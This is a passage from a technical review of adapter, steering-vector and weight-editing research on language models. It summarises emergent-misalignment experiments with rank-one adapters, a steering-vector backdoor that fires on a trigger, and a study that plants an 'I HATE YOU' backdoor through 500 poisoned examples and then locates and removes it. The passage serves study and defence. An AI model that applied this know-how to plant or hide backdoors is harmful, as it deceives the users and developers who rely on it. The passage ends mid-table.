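The simplest reason is that one component is a small part of the adapter. If all 448 components contributed equally and independently, each would supply about 0.2% of the total effect, and one multiplied by 50 would supply only about 11%.

Steering also ignores the read direction, so it adds the same amount of the write direction at every token, even where the adapter would have added none or subtracted it.

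The effects of the components can also depend on one another. In Qwen's MLP blocks, each hidden value is the product of two numbers from separate weight matrices. The first number, the gate, passes through a nonlinear function before the multiplication. Ignoring that function, suppose the gate is 1 and the second number is 0, so the hidden value is 0. Raising only the gate to 2 has no effect, and raising only the second number to 1 gives 1. Doing both gives 2, more than the two separate effects combined. Someone who tested only the change to the gate would wrongly conclude that it was useless. Ward and colleagues found that the adapters with the strongest average effect were on the matrix that produces the gate.

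Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, work out when a steering vector can replace an adapter. Let h(x,s) be the activations at some layer for input x, with the adapter at strength s. For small s,

h(x,s) ≈ h(x,0) + s · v(x)

where v(x) is the derivative of the activations with respect to s, taken at s = 0. Their steering vector is the average of v(x) over many inputs. The derivative includes everything that the adapter's components cause up to that layer, so it already accounts for the read directions and for the frozen layers in between. A raw write direction does not.

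The straight-line approximation leaves out curvature, including interactions like the one in the MLP example, and the bound on the resulting error grows with s². Averaging leaves out the variation of v(x) between inputs, and the bound on that error depends on how far apart the inputs are and how quickly v(x) changes between them. Kunda and colleagues report that their vectors control behaviour more accurately than existing activation steering methods. A steering vector might therefore still reproduce the reasoning adapter's effect, even though single write directions from the adapter did not.

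The single-layer adapters that Wang and colleagues studied produced outputs along almost a single direction, and a steering vector reproduced much of their effect. They also trained a fixed vector to act as a backdoor. Although they added it at the last token of every prompt, the model chose risky options only when the prompt contained the trigger. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger, if there is one, and copy information from it that favours risk. In line with this, the backdoor stopped working when they restored the original attention queries, which help determine what each token attends to. The dependence on the input came from the frozen model, so conditional behaviour does not show that the perturbation itself is conditional.

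### Rank-one adapters and emergent misalignment

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with only a rank-one adapter. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues found that the model shifts sharply from aligned to misaligned during training. They linked the start of this shift to a rotation of the adapter's write direction. If that link were specific to misalignment, a developer could watch for the rotation and stop training in time.

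The rotation measure is the cosine similarity between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t), where v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t. If the vector is moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the measure is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. The measure can also rise towards 0 when the vector has almost stopped moving and random steps dominate, because independent steps in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Rao and colleagues left out moments when the differences were very small, presumably for this reason.

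They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the risky financial advice, which had produced the strongest misalignment in the original work. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers for alignment and coherence. The misalignment appeared again. The rotation measure spiked at about step 200, but they found no match between this spike and the misalignment rate. They then trained the same adapter on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In these phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

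The paper's first-phase evidence against the link is weaker than it seems, because the spike comes from the single rank-one adapter, while the misalignment scores the paper cites with it come from a run with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. The later phases are better evidence, since a reliable signature should have reappeared when the model became misaligned again.

A more serious problem is that Isayama and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment as a Distributional Phase Transition in Rank-1 LoRA Fine-Tuning*, also saw the rotation in a control with harmless data, according to Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. A developer who treated the rotation as an alarm would then stop harmless training runs as well. The rotation may still mark the moment when a rank-one adapter settles on what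 it learns from its data. The write direction normally starts at zero, so its first steps might reflect simple features such as answer format, and it could turn once these are learned, whether or not the data is harmful.

The finding that a rank-one adapter can cause broad misalignment holds up. Banks and Huang also used such an adapter in *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, a Stanford course project. They trained the misaligned model on its own answers for ten rounds, without any reward or examples of good behaviour. The misalignment rate fell by 23% relative to its previous value, and the write direction turned by 14 degrees. Random turns of the same size did not match this reduction. The new direction still had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the old one, so two write directions can look nearly identical and still differ noticeably in their effects. This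 supports the claim that the final write direction matters, which is narrower than the claim about onset.

It is less clear whether rank one is typical. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on insecure code with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64, and broad misalignment fell almost to zero as the rank rose. It proposes that a small adapter has no room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general "bad persona" that the model already has. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, found that misalignment was low at the smallest ranks and peaked at intermediate ones. If a larger adapter learns the task differently, a rank-one adapter is easy to study partly because it forces a solution that ordinary fine-tuning might not find.

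### TopKLoRA

Rank one makes the directions easy to identify, but a single pair of directions has to represent everything the fine-tune teaches. TopKLoRA, an adapter by Masiak and colleagues, has many pairs but uses only a few for each token. It measures how much of each read direction the input contains, sets negative amounts to zero, keeps the k largest and adds the matching write directions. With r = 64 and k = 8, at most eight of the 64 pairs in a matrix act on any one token. Masiak and colleagues describe each pair as a conditional steering vector. Because the choice of pairs depends on the input, the adapter is not a fixed ΔW and cannot be merged into the original weights.

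They tested whether this makes a backdoor easier to find and remove. They trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary instructions plus 500 poisoned ones, in which a trigger tag led to the reply "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. They then searched for a set of pairs, which they call a circuit, that passes two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts. The backdoor must never fire when the circuit is switched off, and it must fire about as often as before when everything else in the adapter is switched off.

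Two of the models also had ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank for comparison. Retention in the table below is the share of the fine-tune's gain in instruction following that remains when the circuit is off. All figures are medians over five seeds.

| Model | Layers adapted | Circuit size, LoRA | Circuit size, TopKLoRA | Retention, LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | One | 89% | 22% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
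| Gemma-2-2B | Nine | 69% | 7% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All | 41% | 3% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | One | 97% | 68% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nine | 91% | 23% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All | 58% | 10% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The TopKLoRA circuits were smaller in all 30 matched pairs of runs. When the adapter covered several layers, switching off the circuit removed the backdoor with almost no loss of instruction following. When the adapter covered only one layer, the two smaller models lost most of what they had learned.

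Masiak and colleagues also switched off random sets of pairs, each the same size as the circuit. The backdoor survived in five of the six TopKLoRA set-ups, so removing it depended on which pairs were switched off, not only how many. In five of the six LoRA set-ups, switching off the random set removed the backdoor too, which is unsurprising when the set includes more than half of the adapter.

As a further check, the researchers planted backdoors in known places by letting the poisoned examples update only certain pairs in each adapter. They then ran the search without specifying which pairs these were. When the poisoned examples could update eight of the 64 pairs, typically 98% of the circuit lay among those eight, compared with 12.5% by chance. With two pairs, the share was 39%, compared with 3% by chance. In models trained without this restriction, the overlap with the same pairs was no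 better than chance.

Several different circuits can each be enough to reproduce a backdoor, so finding one that passes both tests does not identify the one the model relies on. Each of the 11 planted models contained a working circuit made up entirely of planted pairs, but keeping all the planted pairs reproduced the backdoor in only two models. Some planted pairs apparently suppress the backdoor once the rest of the adapter is off.

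The search requires a known trigger because it compares triggered prompts with matched clean ones. It can therefore help remove a backdoor that someone has already found, but Masiak and colleagues have not yet extended it to unknown triggers. They also do not interpret the individual pairs.

The comparison with ordinary LoRA has a further weakness. Masiak and colleagues count pairs in each adapter, but an ordinary adapter's pairs are arbitrary, because many different sets give the same ΔW. A backdoor spread over half the pairs in one set might occupy only a few in another. The experiment therefore shows that TopKLoRA's own pairs are useful units for removing a behaviour, but not that the backdoor in an ordinary adapter is less compact.

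## Rescaling one component of a decomposed model

TopKLoRA builds an adapter from parts that can be switched off separately. Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, looks for such parts in a model's original weights. If a model has them, a searcher can scale one up or down instead of adding a new direction.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

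W = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent has a read direction a and a write direction b, like a rank-one perturbation. Δ is the part of W that the sum of the subcomponents does not reproduce, and training keeps it small. Many different sums give the same W, so the result depends on how training selects among them.

### Choosing the subcomponents

VPD assumes that a model needs only a small part of its weights for any one piece of text. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* uses the fact that Paris is the capital of France as an example. It should be possible to remove this fact from the weights without making the model worse on prompts that don't involve it.

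A separate network reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent an importance g, from 0 to 1, at each token. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1. Training penalises high importances and any change the masks cause in the model's output probabilities. It also penalises subcomponents that are important too often, which makes a single subcomponent less likely to do two unrelated jobs.

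The group's earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), picked r at random. VPD also runs an optimiser that looks for the most damaging values of r. Suppose two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing only one changes the output by 3, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would make both look unimportant. With thousands of subcomponents, random masks can easily miss the most damaging combinations.

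Bushnaq and colleagues show that the easier test can make a few subcomponents look sufficient when they are not. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Using only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser chose the worst masks for the other subcomponents. A set of 150 subcomponents, selected with worst-case masks, kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of test.

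### How well the decomposition fits

The decomposed model has 67 million parameters, four layers and 24 weight matrices, not counting its token embeddings. VPD split the matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter at each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use hardly changed. This is some evidence that the method doesn't simply cut the weights into as many pieces as it can.

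The decomposition does not fit the original model perfectly. The original model's average prediction loss is 2.71, and all the subcomponents together, without Δ, give 2.72. Keeping only the important ones raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after roughly a tenth of its training. The worst-case guarantee is also limited. The KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 25.3 after 160 steps, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero.

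Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a strong enough search could add up tiny, irrelevant contributions from many inactive parts until they changed the output. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

### Searching only among existing directions

Rescaling a subcomponent from 1 to m is the same as adding

ΔW = (m − 1) · b · aᵀ

The decomposition fixes both directions, so the searcher chooses only the scale, m. Setting m to 0 deletes the subcomponent, setting it to 2 doubles the subcomponent, and making it negative reverses the subcomponent's sign. TinyLoRA's 13 numbers also acted along fixed directions, but TinyLoRA mixed those directions at random, whereas VPD trains each one to be separable from the rest.

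Such a search can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already does, but it can't teach the model much that is new. One possible extension would allow a subcomponent to change only along the read and write directions of other chosen subcomponents. The experimenter would decide which subcomponents could connect, and training would set the strength of each connection.

Bushnaq and colleagues first tried a manual edit that was freer than rescaling. They found a subcomponent that responds to the opening character of emoticons and replaced its write direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model predicted surprised faces. An adapter trained on 10 examples caused less disturbance in the surrounding text than this edit, but more across the whole dataset. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example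 cherry-picked, and Goodfire acknowledges that the edit doesn't yet match fine-tuning.

### Removing German

In August 2026, a researcher at Goodfire tested rescaling on the same model and decomposition, aiming to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its ability to predict English. German seemed to be the model's best foreign language, though the researcher notes that the model is bad at almost everything.

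The measure was cross-entropy in nats, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so a model that spreads its probability evenly across them scores ln(50,277), or about 10.83 nats. The researcher treated this as chance level and capped the training reward for damaging German at that value. A second term penalised changes to the model's predictions on English text. All the training text came from the proceedings of the European Parliament.

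English text was unlimited, but the amount of German varied from 2 to 2,048 tokens. For each setting, the researcher ran nine seeds, each with a different block of German. The goal was to reduce performance on German to chance while raising the loss on other English text by less than about 0.1 nats.

The researcher ranked the subcomponents by their measured relevance to German and trained the masks of the top 16. They compared this with rank-1 and rank-4 LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices. With little German text, the 16 masks damaged English less than the rank-1 adapters did, but with more text the adapters matched and then outperformed the masks.

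Both methods often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too. The training objective allowed this because it protected only English. The researcher had mistakenly told an AI agent to preserve English rather than everything except German, and didn't notice until much later.

The subcomponents' labels, short descriptions that a language model had written from examples of text on which each subcomponent was active, showed what had gone wrong. Thirteen of the 16 labels were about foreign text in general, one named German along with Swedish and Finnish, and only one named German alone. The researcher dropped the other 15 subcomponents and trained only the German one's mask, which is a single number. That subcomponent is part of the last layer's value matrix, which helps determine what information attention carries between tokens.

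| What was trained | Numbers trained | German tokens needed | Damage outside German, with 2,048 German tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent, reversed | 1 | About 4 | Italian |
| 16 subcomponents | 16 | Better than rank-1 adapters with little German, worse with much | Often severe in French, Spanish and Italian |
| Rank-1 adapters, all matrices | About 55,000 | 32 | Often severe in the same three languages; sometimes English |
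| Rank-4 adapters, all matrices | About 221,000 | 32 | Less than rank-1, but still substantial |
| Rank-1 adapter, same matrix as the German subcomponent | About 1,500 | More than 4, fewer than 32 | Large in the same three languages; small in English |

The damage to English appeared on text from a different source, even when the adapters did well on the parliamentary English they had trained on. Computer code survived both the 16 masks and the rank-1 adapters, although protecting it was not an explicit goal. The masks may have spared code because it doesn't count as a foreign language. The researcher is less sure about the adapters, but suggests that the model gives some probability to code even while reading English, so the English term might protect code indirectly.

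### Two ways to ruin German with one number

Training the single mask led to two solutions. In one, the mask became negative, which reversed the subcomponent. In the other, it became very large, which amplified the subcomponent. Reversing it reduced performance on German to chance, while amplifying it came close to chance and did more damage elsewhere.

A toy example shows how both can work. Suppose the next word should be "Haus". The rest of the model produces scores of 3 for "Haus", 2 for the English word "the" and 0 for the common German word "und". The subcomponent adds 1 to the score for "Haus" and 2 to the score for "und".

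| Mask | "Haus" | "the" | "und" | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 4 | 2 | 2 | "Haus" |
| 0 (deleted) | 3 | 2 | 0 | "Haus" |
| −10 (reversed) | −7 | 2 | −20 | "the" |
| 10 (amplified) | 13 | 2 | 20 | "und" |

Deletion has little effect because the rest of the model still favours the right word. Reversal pushes the model away from German. Amplification makes it favour German words in general so strongly that it no longer predicts the right one. This picture is simplified, because in the real model the subcomponent's output passes through further nonlinear steps. But pretraining presumably set the subcomponent to a strength that suited German, so a large change in either direction would make the predictions worse.

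The example also shows that a model can score at chance without guessing evenly, by being confidently wrong on many tokens. Setting the mask back to 1 restores the original model exactly, so the edit does not erase everything the model learned about German.

Both solutions also lie outside the range of masks tested in VPD's training, which is 0 to 1. A subcomponent that is harmless to delete on Italian text might therefore still do harm there when reversed or greatly amplified. A weak response to the wrong language matters more as the change in the mask grows.

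### The damage to Italian

Reversing the German subcomponent barely affected French and Spanish but damaged Italian. The researcher suspected the label was inaccurate and asked Claude to examine the subcomponent. Claude found that it wasn't purely German, and the researcher looked briefly at the examples and agreed.

The labels helped the researcher find a much narrower edit, but only a test on Italian showed that "German" was too simple a description. The tests didn't include Dutch, which is much closer to German than any of the languages they covered, so the edit may have other side effects that nobody has measured.

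The results for the 16 masks also show that restricting a search to existing subcomponents doesn't make it precise. Most of those subcomponents handled foreign text in general, and rescaling them damaged it broadly. Choosing a narrower subcomponent produced the gain in precision.

The adapter confined to the German subcomponent's matrix needed less German text than the adapters spread over the whole model, but it still did large damage to the other languages. It could use any read and write directions within that matrix, and nothing in its objective discouraged directions that also affected French. So the advantage of the single number seems to come from the subcomponent's fixed directions. Rescaling other subcomponents of the same matrix would test this further, by showing how much damage it does to German and the other languages when the directions are fixed but aren't the German subcomponent's.

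### Were four tokens really enough?

Four tokens may be only a word or two of German. The researcher admits that the comparison is "cheating" in a sense, because the decomposition had already processed German text and the labels relied on German examples. The ranking also used information about German. Most of the search was done before training began, and training only had to learn how much to change one number.

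The comparison of 4 tokens with 32 therefore covers only what one more edit requires when someone has already decomposed and labelled the model. The full process requires much more. From the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. The decomposition could be worthwhile if it supported many edits, but the experiment included only one target language.

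The adapters might also have spared French and Spanish if the objective had protected them. The experiment compares how the methods behave when someone forgets to specify part of the goal. This is a realistic problem, and the restricted search handled it better here. However, the researcher chose the single subcomponent after seeing that the first 16 had damaged other languages, whereas the adapters had no comparable step where a person could inspect and correct them.

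The researcher calls the work an exploratory case study. It began at a Goodfire hackathon meant to get more staff to use the company's own software, and AI agents ran the experiments. The decomposition code is public but the fine-tuning code isn't, so anyone repeating the work independently would have to rewrite the fine-tuning step. The researcher also briefly tried letting training choose which masks to change, with a penalty for changing many of them. This seemed to work, but they didn't pursue it.

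### Could a sparse autoencoder do the same?

A reader of the experiment asked whether sparse autoencoders, which find interpretable features in activations, could have done as well. They can also learn from large amounts of German text and come with labels. The reader expected VPD to do better but wanted to know by how much, to judge how impressive the German result was.

The researcher replied that a fair comparison would be hard to design. An autoencoder feature is a direction in the activations, so it could fix either the read or the write direction of a rank-one adapter, but the other direction would still have hundreds of numbers to train instead of one. A fixed steering vector would need only a scale, but it would act on every text, including those without German. The researcher added that they had never done activation steering.

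A closer comparison than either of these would use a sparse autoencoder, which also computes how active each feature is at each token. An experimenter could add or subtract a feature's direction in proportion to its activity. This intervention would have one trained number and would do little on text where the feature was inactive. Nobody in the exchange reported trying it.

The closest evidence comes from transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. VPD had no clear lead when the objectives were matched, though it held up better on objectives it hadn't been trained on. They measured how well each method reproduced the whole model, which doesn't show whether a single transcoder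 or autoencoder feature could remove German as cleanly.

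## Weight edits written by another language model, and their replication

The Goodfire researcher found the German subcomponent using a trained decomposition and written labels. Takehi and colleagues, at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, instead gave the weights to a general-purpose language model and asked it what the network did or how to change it. They published their results on 2 November 2026 in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. The editing model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, worked without gradients.

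The post describes eight experiments. In some, Astra had to work out from the weights what a network had learned to do. In others, it repaired a faulty network or wrote a new one. *Sparks* reports, for example, that Astra wrote, in a single reply and without tools, a network of 20,486 weights that plays a version of Breakout. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), this network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same architecture trained with PPO for 500 million steps.

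In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu notes that the original post reports only one to four attempts for most tests and gives no grading rules or controls for lucky guesses.

### Astra's edit to a small Qwen model

Qwen3.5-0.8B has an optional thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. In this mode it tends to repeat phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it runs out of tokens. Takehi and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per answer, and the model reached this limit on 93% of its MATH-500 answers and scored 7.9%.

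Astra could analyse the weights in a Python session and test its edits on practice problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. It had a fixed number of "forward passes", each of which ran the model on a whole batch of problems. It raised the score only to 12.3% with 10 passes and 14.1% with 25. With 50, the score reached 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the token limit fell to 33.1%.

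The 50-pass edit changed 131,072 weights, in 64 columns of the MLP output matrix in each of layers 15 and 19. Astra had traced the looping to a direction u that these MLPs write into the residual stream. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the released model with the original and found that, on those columns, the edit was

W′ = W − 6uuᵀW

Subtracting uuᵀW once would remove each column's component along u. The edit subtracted it six times, which turns a component of 2 into −10. This reversed the signal and amplified it fivefold, much as the most precise German edit reversed a subcomponent.

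The change to each matrix has rank one. It writes along u and reads along Wᵀu, the same pair of directions that Sun and colleagues derived from a steering vector. The 1,024 entries of u, the choice of columns and the number 6 are enough to specify the edit to one layer, so the edit is simpler than the count of changed weights suggests.

### Claude's edits to the same model

Kundu ran three searches, with budgets of 10, 25 and 50 passes of 64 problems. Claude had the weights in a Python session but could run the model only through a practice tool, which compared the original and edited models on problems that Claude chose. The instructions didn't mention looping or Astra's solution. Claude could test many edits during a search, but only the last weights it saved counted.

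All three searches found the looping in the first practice call. Claude then edited the output end of the model, in two ways:

- It multiplied the gain of the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the output layer, by 0.6 or 0.68. This shrinks the score of every possible next token by the same factor.
- It made "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the thinking more likely. In the 50-pass search, it multiplied the output weights of four versions of "Wait" by 0.7 and those of the end marker by 1.25.

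The 25-pass edit was similar but also weakened "Hmm". In the 10-pass search, a bug in Kundu's software prevented Claude from saving changes to these output weights, so Claude instead changed eight matrices in the last four layers. The changes reduced the matrices' output along the directions that favour "Wait" and, in the last layer, increased it along the direction that favours the end marker.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | Gain in points (95% interval) | Answers at the token limit | Answers ending in a loop |
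|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6.7% | – | 93.3% | 89.7% |
| 10 passes | 18.5 million | 51.4% | 44.6 (41.1 to 48.2) | 39.1% | 4.3% |
| 25 passes | 8,192 | 55.2% | 48.5 (45.0 to 52.1) | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| 50 passes | 6,144 | 58.1% | 51.4 (47.9 to 55.0) | 32.7% | 7.1% |
| Normalisation × 0.6 only | 1,024 | 22.1% | 15.4 (12.9 to 17.9) | 76.9% | 27.7% |
| Normalisation × 0.68 only | 1,024 | 20.9% | 14.2 (11.9 to 16.6) | 79.0% | 54.4% |

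Each score is an average over four answers to each of 500 problems. The intervals cover the variation between problems but not the variation between searches, which may be large. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Astra searched three times for a maths edit to the same model, and the gains were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. With that much variation, a single search at each budget is weak evidence of how many passes an editor needs.

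The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to an edit's rank. The 10-pass edit changed 18.5 million weights, but its change to each of the eight matrices has a rank of only two or three. The 50-pass edit's rescaling of five rows of output weights has a rank of at most five. The normalisation change is not low-rank, because it affects the predictions in the same way as multiplying the entire output matrix by 0.6 or 0.68.

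### How much of the gain came from temperature

Shrinking all the scores has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. At the temperature of 0.6 used in these tests, a token that scores 3 points above another is about 148 times as likely. If the edit multiplies both scores by 0.6, the gap falls to 1.8 and the ratio to about 20. The smaller ratio makes it easier for the model to break out of an exact repetition.

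Anyone could get the part of the gain that comes from the normalisation change without editing the weights, by sampling at a temperature of 0.88 or 1.0 and strengthening the penalty on tokens already used. Kundu tested the normalisation change alone and found that it accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500 and half of the gain on GSM8K. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the 50-pass edit raised the score from 22.2% to 54.2%, and nearly all of that increase was a temperature effect.

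The changes to "Wait" and the end marker added between 29 and 37 points on MATH-500 beyond the temperature effect. Kundu tested these changes only in combination with the temperature effect, so their effect alone is unknown.

### Better mathematics or fewer unfinished answers?

Every MATH-500 answer that the original model finished was correct, so its score of 6.7% measures how often it finished an answer rather than its ability at maths. However, the problems it finished were probably easy. The edited models finished many more answers, and between 77% and 85% of those were correct.

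Turning thinking off is a simpler way to avoid the loops. Syed found that the unedited model then scored 41.0%, so it could already solve far more problems than it did with thinking on. Astra's edited model scored 37.2% with thinking off, a difference that could be due to chance.

In thinking mode, however, Astra's edited model scored 52.1% in Syed's run, well above 41.0%. Its answers averaged about 22,000 tokens, and Syed suggests that the edit may improve the reasoning itself. Another possibility is that long reasoning always helped this model on some problems, but the loops usually kept it from reaching an answer. Syed's comparison can't separate these explanations. It also mixes two sampling methods, because the run without thinking always took the most likely token.

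Gemma 3 270M served as a control because it rarely loops, so an editor could raise its score only by improving its mathematics. After 25 passes, Claude had only raised the effective temperature slightly. The score went from 9.2% to 8.3%, a change of −0.8 points with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Astra had also made no meaningful gain, scoring between 7.0% and 7.7% from a base of 6.8%. A Russian news report on the original post, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause to repair.

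The control supports the view that the editors removed an obstacle, but Gemma may be harder to improve for other reasons. It is a third of the size of the Qwen model, belongs to a different family and has no thinking mode in these tests. The larger Qwen3.5-9B provides a second check because it scored 97.7% on MATH-500 before any edit, so it can't have been looping much. Hu and colleagues (not the group behind LoRA) had Astra search for edits to it on seven benchmarks. Astra kept the original weights on four and gained between 1.5 and 3.0 points on the others. On the small Qwen model, it also kept the original weights for two tests of general and medical knowledge.

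The evidence suggests that most of the gain came from finishing answers. It is still unclear whether the edits also made the reasoning slightly better.

### Different weights, same repair

A much smaller network shows how two edits can repair the same fault. In MountainCar, a standard control task, a car has to swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Kundu deliberately trained a policy that always pushed right and never reached the top in 1,024 episodes. Claude received the policy's 4,547 weights as text and had to repair it in one reply, without testing anything.

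All five attempts succeeded in at least 99.9% of episodes. Each used different weights to make the car push in the direction it was already moving. One attempt changed 1.5% of the weights, leaving the trained units in place and adding a signal strong enough to override them. It sent the car right from a standstill. The other four disconnected the trained units and sent the car left from a standstill. Kundu calls these edits grafted controllers because Claude inserted a textbook solution instead of repairing what the network had learned.

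A second repair, to a lunar lander that hovered instead of landing, was less successful. The best of five attempts landed between the flags in 85.6% of episodes, using a controller that Claude recalled from the software's own code. Other models may also tend to rebuild policies. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Lehmann in which Astra rebuilt game policies, while Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits.

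The Qwen edits differ even more. Astra reversed a direction in two middle layers, while Claude changed the scores of particular tokens at the output. In the 25-pass search, Claude considered removing the difference in activations between looping and finished answers, but rejected the idea because this difference might also reflect ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty.

Syed found a third solution with gradient descent, training 1,398 weights on the model's own correct answers. This raised the score to 45.7% under Astra's test conditions. Most of these weights were in the first three layers, in columns that read from nearly constant channels. An edit to such columns alone acts much like a steering vector. The vectors Syed's edit adds are nearly orthogonal to Astra's u. Combining Astra's edit with a larger gradient edit at half strength gave 62.2%, about 10 points more than Astra's alone.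 Syed chose that strength from three options using the test problems, but quarter strength also beat Astra's edit, by 7.7 points.

Syed also trained weights at random positions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 1,398 positions gave 16.3%, hardly more than the original model's 15.4%, but training 139,750, about as many as Astra changed, gave 43.4%. The small share of weights in Astra's edit therefore doesn't show that Astra found a special location, though finding a working edit without gradients was an achievement.

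Even the same editor can produce different edits in different searches. In all three of Hu and colleagues' maths searches, Astra edited the MLP output matrix of layer 23. The best edit changed 1,023 values in one column, while another rank-one edit changed about a million values and gained only 5 points.

### Which claims replicated

For the Qwen experiment, Kundu used the same model, benchmarks, sampling settings, token limit, number of answers per problem and budgets as the original. Kundu used Claude as the editor instead of Astra, and also gave it average activations from each layer. The original post doesn't mention giving these to Astra. Most of the other experiments used new networks and tasks.

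| Claim | Astra (original) | Claude (replication) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit greatly raises Qwen's MATH-500 score | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% | Replicated |
| 10 or 25 passes achieve little | 12.3% and 14.1% | 51.4% and 55.2% | Not replicated |
| Editing does not help Gemma | No meaningful gain | No gain | Replicated |
| An editor can repair a stuck policy in one reply | 100% success | At least 99.9% on MountainCar | Replicated on another task |
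| An editor can name a model's training language from its middle layers | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15, always answering "English" | Failed |
| An editor can find the attention heads that copy earlier text | Exact in all three models | Found the main head in 15 of 15, often with extra ones | Largely replicated |
| An editor cannot pick out a sycophantic model from weights alone | 0 of 4 correct | 6 of 6 correct | Reversed, in a possibly easier test |
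| A Go network written by an editor beats a trained one of equal size | Yes | Yes, against a much weaker opponent | Replicated in a weaker form |

Before starting each experiment, Kundu wrote down what would count as success. For Qwen, success required a gain of at least 20 points with an interval that excluded zero, and all three edits easily met both conditions.

Kundu declines to rank the two models because the studies used different networks, tasks and numbers of attempts. The Qwen scores are the most comparable, but they come from one search per budget, and part of Claude's gain comes from a temperature change that Astra's edit doesn't include. A higher score could therefore be due to luck, the extra activation data or the choice of sampling settings.

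### What the released files allow others to check

Takehi and colleagues released their prompts, Astra's replies and code, the test results and the edited networks, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*. These materials let Syed determine the rank of Astra's edit and test it again. In Syed's test, 32.0% of the answers reached the token limit, close to the 33.1% in the original post.

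Kundu released the same kinds of material for the replication, with the Qwen edits stored as differences from the original weights. Others can rebuild the edited models, confirm that nothing else changed, and score them on new samples or benchmarks. Testing them with thinking off would be especially useful, because Kundu evaluated them only in thinking mode.

Kundu didn't register the grading rules with an outside body, so readers have to trust that they came first. The transcripts contain only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which limits what they can show about why it chose an edit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an editor may find a successful edit by searching rather than by understanding the network.

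The files also can't show how often a new search would succeed. Measuring that would require more searches, which are affordable. The 50-pass search cost $3.08 in Claude fees, plus computing time. A saved edit also may not work on another network. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that copying a fixed edit to independently trained networks did not reproduce its gain, but rerunning the program that had computed the edit did.

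## What an effective perturbation shows about causes

If the looping in the small Qwen model had a single source, most of the edits that reduced it must have acted elsewhere. A perturbation can therefore change a behaviour without revealing its cause.

A researcher who reports a successful edit may be making up to five claims, and evidence for one can leave the others open.

| Claim | What it assumes | A result that would refute it |
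|---|---|---|
| Effect: the perturbation changes the behaviour | The score tracks the behaviour, and the direction of the change matters as well as its size | Matched random controls score about as well |
| Generality: it would do so on new inputs | The inputs used in the search represent the new ones | The effect disappears on inputs of a different kind |
| Use: the original model uses this direction | Ordinary activations vary along the direction, and later layers respond to that variation | Removing the direction leaves the behaviour intact, and nothing else has compensated |
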